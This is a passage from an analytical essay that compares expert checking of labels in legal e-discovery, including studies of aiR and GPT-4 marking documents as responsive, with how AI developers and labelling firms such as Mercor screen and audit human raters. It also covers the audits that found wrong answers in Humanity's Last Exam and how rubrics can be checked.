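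But the sample had only 73 positives. If four more of the 124 documents the reviewers marked had matched the expert's, their overlap would have risen from 0.32 to 0.36. A rough 95% interval for the reviewers' overlap runs from 0.25 to 0.40. The difference between the two overlaps is somewhat more reliable than that interval implies, because both come from the same documents, but it could still easily be chance.

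The same caution applies to aiR, whose overlap with the expert was 0.275 at the liberal cut-off and 0.421 at the strict one. At the strict cut-off, it agreed with him more closely than the reviewers or S-CAL did. Cormack and Grossman do not emphasize this result, perhaps because the intervals are so wide.

They also note that the study covered only one legal matter, and a notorious one. A language model may have been trained on a great deal of text about the opioid litigation, which would not help it in a private dispute without press coverage.

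### The expert's second look

After the expert finished his blind review, Redgrave showed him 151 documents that he had marked not responsive and aiR had marked responsive. This time he could see aiR's explanation for each and the passages it cited. He changed ten labels to responsive and moved six documents to "borderline".

Keeling interprets the label changes as corrections. The expert had overlooked some evidence and recognised it when he saw it in aiR's output. He was not deferring to the software, since he kept his original label on 135 of the 151 documents. If the ten new labels are right, his blind review had found only 73 of 83 responsive documents and missed 12%.

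Cameron treats 12% as a minimum. He is probably right, because nobody rechecked the roughly 770 sampled documents that both the expert and aiR had rejected. He also offers another reading, that aiR persuaded the expert. A fluent explanation with citations can make a doubtful document look responsive, and no second expert checked whether the explanations were sound. The worry is reasonable, because raters in other experiments did worse when a mistaken AI assistant showed them its reasoning. But Cameron goes too far when he writes that the study caught automation bias "happening in real conditions", since by his own account the data fit both readings.

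The Redgrave expert might also have changed some of his labels after a second reading without aiR's comments. Experts change some of their labels when they reread documents with no help, as Grossman and the Virginia archivist did. The Redgrave expert changed 7% of his labels on documents that included many close calls. Redgrave had no comparison group of documents that he reread without aiR's comments, so the effect of the comments is unknown.

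The exercise could also only improve aiR's scores, because the expert saw again only documents that aiR had marked responsive. Each changed label therefore turned an apparent mistake by aiR into a success. Counting the ten changes would raise its precision from 28.6% to about 33% and its recall to 89%. The published results avoid this problem by using the blind labels.

Cameron proposes improving the test by running it in both directions, so that the expert also sees arguments against documents he had accepted, and by placing an independent expert above the first. It would also help to include some rereading without AI comments and some explanations that the researchers knew to be wrong. An expert who accepted the wrong explanations as often as the right ones would be responding to the writing rather than the evidence.

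### Instructions in place of training labels

Experts teach active-learning software through examples, but they instruct a generative tool mostly in prose. *Beyond the Bar*, by Omrani, Yang and colleagues, describes an early test of the generative approach, conducted in 2024 in a live American lawsuit with 133,638 documents. Several of the authors worked for Relativity.

Senior attorneys had already written a review protocol for the human team. The researchers copied the parts that defined responsiveness, named the important people and terms, and described the issues. They left out the sections on privilege and personal data, which a human reviewer can ignore but which might distract a language model. The software sent this text to GPT-4 with one document at a time. GPT-4 had to quote any passages that suggested the document was responsive, give arguments for and against responsiveness, and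 then choose a score. Scores of "borderline" and above counted as responsive.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| First-level reviewers | 55% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 61% |

The pattern resembles Redgrave's, with the reviewers missing a lot and the language models marking too much. GPT-4 worked from only the first version of the protocol, whereas the reviewers could learn about the case as they went and had some of their work double-checked.

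Senior attorneys set the correct labels for 547 documents while looking at both the reviewers' decisions and GPT-4's output. GPT-4's reasoning could therefore influence every label used for scoring, whereas in the Redgrave study aiR's reasoning could influence only the second look. When the reviewers and GPT-4 disagreed, the attorneys sided with each about half the time, so they were not simply following GPT-4. Even so, the 96% is less trustworthy than a figure from a blind sample.

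Experts still label documents under this arrangement, but to test the instructions. According to Relativity's documentation for aiR, users should run a draft prompt on documents that people have already labelled and look at the mismatches. A mismatch may show that an instruction is unclear or that the prompt needs to define an acronym or a code word. The user revises and reruns the prompt until the results match reasonably well, then tests it on 50 more documents before running it on a larger set. The test needs new documents because a prompt rewritten to fit 50 examples will look better on those examples than on other documents.

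The test documents also have to resemble the rest of the collection. Relativity quotes Ben Sexton of the e-discovery company JND, who calls this vital for validation. Teams therefore try to settle which documents are under review before they start refining the prompt.

Writing instructions does not necessarily save an expert's time. A cost model in eDiscovery Today's *More Accurate (Gen)AI* (2026) assumes, for simplicity, that the expert spends 20 hours whether training a classifier or writing prompts. The saving is larger when the alternative is a whole team that needs an expert's understanding. In EDRM's *Case Study* (2025), lawyers dealing with nine intricate, interrelated issues in one lawsuit thought it would be hard to build a review team quickly and used prompts instead. According to eDiscovery Today's *Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI* (2025), developing and testing the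 prompts took substantial work but let senior attorneys apply their expertise to far more documents than they could read. The lawyers still had to supplement the results on one issue with ordinary searches, and to both narrow and supplement the results on two others.

A badly worded sentence in a prompt can cause systematic errors across every document of a certain type, whereas a tired reviewer misreads one document and gets the next one right. Prompt errors are easy to fix once somebody notices them, because the team can change the sentence and run the tool again. Correcting a misunderstanding among 24 reviewers means relabelling by hand. But a lawyer who tests a prompt against their own labels won't notice a misreading that is in both the prompt and the labels.

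The results also depend a lot on how well one person writes the prompt. In National Law Review's *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (2024), Grossman, Cormack and Jason Baron, a professor at the University of Maryland's College of Information, compare prompting to keyword search, which works only as well as the searcher. They note that slightly different prompts can produce wildly different answers, and they knew of no study of how much this affects discovery. They also criticize Omrani and colleagues for using a collection with unusually many responsive documents and for not comparing GPT-4 with an established TAR method. The Redgrave study added such a comparison but tried only one set of instructions, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if someone else wrote them.

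Labels may convey information that instructions leave out. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier for each search topic on 64 to 256 labels from a single assessor, deliberately letting it learn that person's habits. These classifiers replaced missing human judgments more reliably than GPT-4o did with general instructions about relevance, and 128 labels per topic were enough to make them useful.

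That test is a poor model of a lawsuit because GPT-4o had no multi-page protocol to work from. But it does suggest that people apply distinctions they haven't written down and may not be able to write down. For example, an expert can label one sales memo as showing reckless disregard and another as not showing it, without being able to explain the difference.

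## How AI developers and labelling firms check their raters

AI developers and the firms that supply their raters mostly decide for themselves how carefully to check the ratings. They have no equivalent of the opponent in a lawsuit, to whom a judge can order a company to show a sample of its labels. They use many of the same methods as law firms, including entrance tests, written guidelines and review by a second person. Much of what outsiders know about these methods comes from research papers, job advertisements and documents that workers have passed to journalists.

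### Entrance tests and changing instructions

One unusually detailed account dates from 2022. To find raters for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues recruited candidates through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling firm Scale AI, then put them through four exercises. Candidates had to:

- flag text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material
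- rank several model outputs by quality
- write answers to sensitive requests, which the researchers marked out of 7
- name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average mark of 6 for the written answers. They treated these as soft cut-offs and used their judgement to make the final choice, without seeing the candidates' names.

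A 75% cut-off is stricter than it sounds. In Stiennon and colleagues' earlier project, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of summary comparisons, so a typical researcher might have failed on that task. The test also selects people who share the researchers' taste, so a candidate who noticed something the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it.

The researchers revised the written instructions during the project as they gave feedback, reworded confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. One revision reversed the raters' priorities. Raters who labelled the training data put helpfulness to the user first, while those who judged the finished model put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers therefore tested the model against a different standard from the one they had trained it on. A law firm that redefined "responsive" halfway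 through a review would have to decide whether to relabel the earlier documents, but Ouyang and colleagues do not mention relabelling any of their data.

All 19 InstructGPT raters who answered an anonymous survey agreed that they knew what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. Yet InstructGPT's raters disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons, so raters can feel sure of their instructions and still apply them differently.

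### Hidden questions and repeat labels

Once raters start work, a developer can mix in questions whose answers it already knows. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) describes a study in which online workers each wrote answers to 15 requests, with three screening questions in the same format. One asked how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry", another asked what a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes, and the third asked for a recipe using eggs and tomatoes.

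Hidden questions catch raters who are not trying. A rater who picks answers at random has a one in eight chance of passing three hidden comparisons, and about one in a thousand of passing ten. Hidden questions are much less useful for telling a good rater from a mediocre one. After 100 hidden comparisons, a rater who is right 80% of the time will usually score between 72% and 88%, and one who is right 70% of the time between 61% and 79%. Because the questions are easy, they also can't show whether a physician knows the current dose of a drug, and anyone who pastes them into a chatbot will probably pass.

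Developers can check the answers rather than the person by having several raters label the same item. NVIDIA dropped ratings that disagreed when it built HelpSteer3. This removes many careless errors, but it also removes pairs of responses on which careful raters have different preferences, and it doesn't catch mistakes that all the raters make.

### The expert labelling business in 2026

Developers used to need raters mainly to say which chatbot reply they preferred. Demand has since moved towards professionals, because a program can test whether code works but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies now pay professionals to write down what good work looks like.

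Scale AI and Surge AI built their businesses on the older kind of rating. Mercor, founded in 2023, began by matching engineers with technology companies and changed course when AI developers asked it to find professionals. OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its 2025 valuation. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), an account by Mercor's chief executive, lists big technology companies, developers of open models and Fortune 500 firms among the company's newer clients. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

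Advertised pay can approach what a subject-matter expert (SME) might charge in a lawsuit. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour. Most of the work evidently pays far less or takes up little of the day. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star. That averages about $133 per contractor per day, which an attorney paid $400 an hour would earn in 20 minutes.

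Mercor uses an AI voice agent to interview candidates for 20 minutes about their CV and their field, and they can retake the interview up to three times. Some roles also require a written exercise in which candidates analyse AI answers using a rubric. These details come from Contrary Research, which writes for investors, and do not show how well an interview score predicts the quality of someone's labels.

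A worker given the pseudonym Katya described working for Mercor to a reporter for The Verge and New York Magazine, who interviewed more than 30 people in the business. 凤凰网 also published the investigation in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Katya had lost her work in content marketing to AI. Mercor had her sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software, then added her to a chat channel with several hundred other workers. The workers invented requests that users might make, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours and then went to another worker for review.

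Katya's managers called the customer only "the client" and did not tell her what the data was for. A first-level reviewer in a lawsuit, by contrast, knows who the parties are and can ask the SME what a request means. A rater who does not know whether an answer is meant for schoolchildren or engineers has to guess how technical it should be, and the next reviewer may have to guess too.

The work was also insecure. The project stopped two days after Katya joined and was then cancelled. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the briefing was 45 minutes after she signed. The job was to grade chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. She was afraid that this job would vanish too, so she worked until she had to sleep. That very likely harmed her judgement, but we can't tell from one worker's story how many bad labels such conditions produce.

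Foody presents it as an advantage that AI developers and corporate clients use the same network of experts to train and evaluate models. This weakens error checking, because the experts who write the tests may share the mistakes of those who trained the model. Mercor may keep the trainers and test writers separate within a project, but Foody does not discuss this.

### Raters who use AI in secret

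Some raters pass their work to a chatbot. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal project documents and spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. The projects can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and supplied what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work. Another said of those caught that "in a group of thousands there are tons".

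The documents describe a second layer of contractors who check the first layer's work. These reviewers may not use AI, even for grammar or translation, and may not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell a rater why they suspect AI, since that would help others to hide it. The secrecy makes sense, but it makes it hard for wrongly accused raters to defend themselves. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches, but it gave no figures.

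This is good evidence that covert AI use happens and that OpenAI's suppliers police it, but not of how common such use is. The contractors were few and anonymous, and nobody can count the people who were never caught.

Cox also interviewed a rater who had worked for several AI companies and either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. A few raters like this should do little damage. Suppose 5% of raters choose at random and 1% always pick the worse answer. Half of the random choices will be wrong, so these raters will make about 3.5% of all labels wrong, and reward models still train well with that many scattered errors. Hidden questions would also expose both kinds of rater quickly.

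Covert AI use is harder to deal with because it can look like careful work. In Kohlenberg and colleagues' study, GPT-4 was far more consistent than the experts. If 10% of raters consulted the same chatbot, they would agree with one another unusually often, and a developer who rewards agreement or weights raters by Dawid and Skene's method might give them extra influence. Their labels could still be accurate, since GPT-4's labels trained a model about as well as the experts' did in that study. But the developer would be paying for human judgement and getting labels that partly reflect a chatbot's output, including any mistakes it makes consistently.

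### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

The best evidence on how many mistakes get past expert review comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is a test rather than training data. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gathered its 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many fields. They published the questions and answers, so outsiders could check them.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that its organisers offered prizes for good questions and sent a question to expert reviewers only if leading AI models had failed it. Reviewers did not have to verify the question writer's reasoning in full if that would take more than five minutes.

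Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 10,000 questions and 5% have a wrong official answer. If models solve 80% of the 9,500 sound questions, 1,900 of those remain. Nearly all of the 500 faulty questions are kept, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. The faulty share therefore rises from 5% to about 21% before any reviewer sees the questions, and a five-minute review is too short to remove many of the faulty ones.

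FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors when it tested an agent on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025 it checked the answers against published research, using human reviewers and AI analysis. About 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its check. Checking against published papers can't confirm an answer that a specialist knows only from laboratory work.

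The organisers responded with their own review and revised their paper. Phan and colleagues estimated expert disagreement on this part of the exam at 18% when several reviewers considered each question. If a single reviewer's objection counted against a question, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Across the exam more broadly, they had estimated disagreement at 15.4% after two main rounds of auditing, each on a sample of 200 questions. They have since started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting.

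Part of the gap between 18% and 25% may be false alarms. If 18% of the questions are faulty, a lone reviewer who spotted them all and wrongly objected to about 9% of the sound ones would flag 25% in total. Or a lone reviewer may sometimes be right and the rest of the group wrong. The organisers' term, "expert disagreement", fits either explanation, while FutureHouse treats a conflict with the literature as an error. Grossman and Cormack had much the same argument with Webber about lawyers' labels.

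Later checks found problems outside chemistry and biology. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) used 99 text-only, multi-step physics questions and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible. Another 11 were found to be unusable during labelling, some because they were badly posed.

The largest correction so far comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions in two stages:

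1. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the reasoning separately. Several AI models attempted each question eight times, which drew attention to answers that the models consistently contradicted. Alibaba's own experts then passed 668 questions unchanged.
2. For questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts proposed corrections independently, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

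The remaining 689 are still uncertain, often because nobody available had the right expertise or because specialists disagreed. Among the questions that did not pass at once, about 38% of the answers in biology and medicine were plainly wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers usually could not decide.

The team also revised questions where only the reasoning was faulty, so the 1,143 revisions do not mean that 46% of the answers were wrong. A better estimate comes from the models' scores. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer changed, and 7.8 points across all text-only questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they made up about 26% of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives nearly the same share for most of the other models.

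| Who checked | Questions | Faulty, disputed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | about 29% |
| Phan and colleagues, one objection enough | Chemistry, biology and health | 25% |
| Phan and colleagues, several reviewers | Chemistry, biology and health | 18% |
| Phan and colleagues, general audit | All subjects | 15.4% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | Text-only physics | 16% |
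| Zhai and colleagues | All text-only questions | about 26% (inferred) |

Zhai and colleagues' corrections may also be biased. Alibaba tested its own Qwen models among others, and using AI models to find suspicious answers could shift the corrected answers towards what models tend to produce. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces that second risk.

Some of the errors are also matters of interpretation. One question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It is about how often the second model accepts the draft when both are the same model. The corrected answer is always, which is true in theory. The original answer was slightly less than always, which an engineer could reasonably defend because computer chips introduce tiny numerical differences.

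The corrections raised the scores of seven models by about 8 to 12 points but left their order essentially unchanged. Changing the assessors in Voorhees's study also had little effect on the order. A developer could therefore still use HLE to compare its models, but rewarding a model for matching the official answers would teach it the incorrect ones too.

Paid training data may contain fewer mistakes than HLE, whose contributors earned prizes for questions that AI models could not answer. The work of Mercor's experts is not selected this way, and another worker reviews it. But HLE had specialist authors and reviewers, and roughly a sixth to a quarter of its answers still failed closer checks. Qualifications and a short review are not enough when checking an answer takes hours.

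### Rubrics and coding protocols

The written instructions for human feedback raters do the same job as the coding protocol in a document review. The two differ in who writes them and how easily anyone can trace a label to a rule.

| | Legal coding protocol | InstructGPT's guidelines | Expert-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The SME | The developer's researchers | Often the expert who writes the task |
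| Who settles an unclear point | The SME, and sometimes a judge | The researchers, or the rater's own judgement | The author, a later reviewer or the client |
| Can a checker trace a decision to a rule? | Partly, through the SME's logged rulings | Rarely, because a ranking combines several rules | Yes, if the grader scores each criterion separately |

InstructGPT's guidelines for the final evaluation show why tracing a ranking is difficult. Raters normally had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could still rank an answer higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. Raters could easily disagree about what counted as "much" or "slightly". In borderline cases, they were to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. In legal review, the request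 defines what is responsive, so a lawyer would not tell a reviewer to settle a doubtful document by personal preference.

Raters also ticked boxes for specific faults, such as harmful advice or failing to follow the instruction. A checker could compare each of those marks with the guidelines, but the overall ranking did not show why the rater preferred one answer to another.

Rubrics solve much of that problem. If an answer about medication earns 7 points out of 10, a pharmacist can see which criterion accounts for the missing 3 and whether the grader applied it properly. But a mistake in a rubric does more harm than a mistake in one preference label. If the rubric's author gives 5 points for the wrong dose, and training produces 16 answers to that question on each of five passes, the mistake will distort up to 80 rewards. A rater who picks the wrong answer spoils only one comparison. Developers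 therefore have more reason to pay a second expert to check a rubric than to check a preference label.

Katya's project had reviewers for its rubrics, but it isn't public whether they solved the problems themselves, as HLE's auditors did, or mostly checked that the criteria were clear and complete.

### What outsiders can check

Independent checks have happened mostly where developers released their data, which outside researchers could then examine without the developer's permission. Some found likely mislabelled pairs in Anthropic's public preference data, and others restored the ratings that NVIDIA had filtered out of HelpSteer2. Outside researchers also found errors in HLE by checking its released data.

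OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public statements of how each company wants its models to behave, but when the feedback data is private, a reader can't tell from them how raters applied the rules to particular answers. A developer may have independent experts relabel a blind sample of its ratings without publishing the results. Cox describes reviewers whose checks became public through leaked documents. A company's silence about a check is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't do the check, and equally weak evidence that the check works.

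A developer that buys data can write a blind audit into its contract with the labelling firm, and companies that buy AI models can ask developers for the results. Legislators could require an outside audit. Someone who sued a developer over a harmful answer could request the rating guidelines and a sample of the labels in discovery, which would put the developer in the position of Uber or Express Scripts.

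The cost would be modest for a large firm. If experts at $400 an hour took two hours to check each of 300 rubrics, the audit would cost $240,000, about 6% of what Mercor pays its contractors in a day. Confidentiality may be the bigger obstacle. Some of OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, which can include personal information, so an outside auditor would need the users' consent or data with the private details removed.
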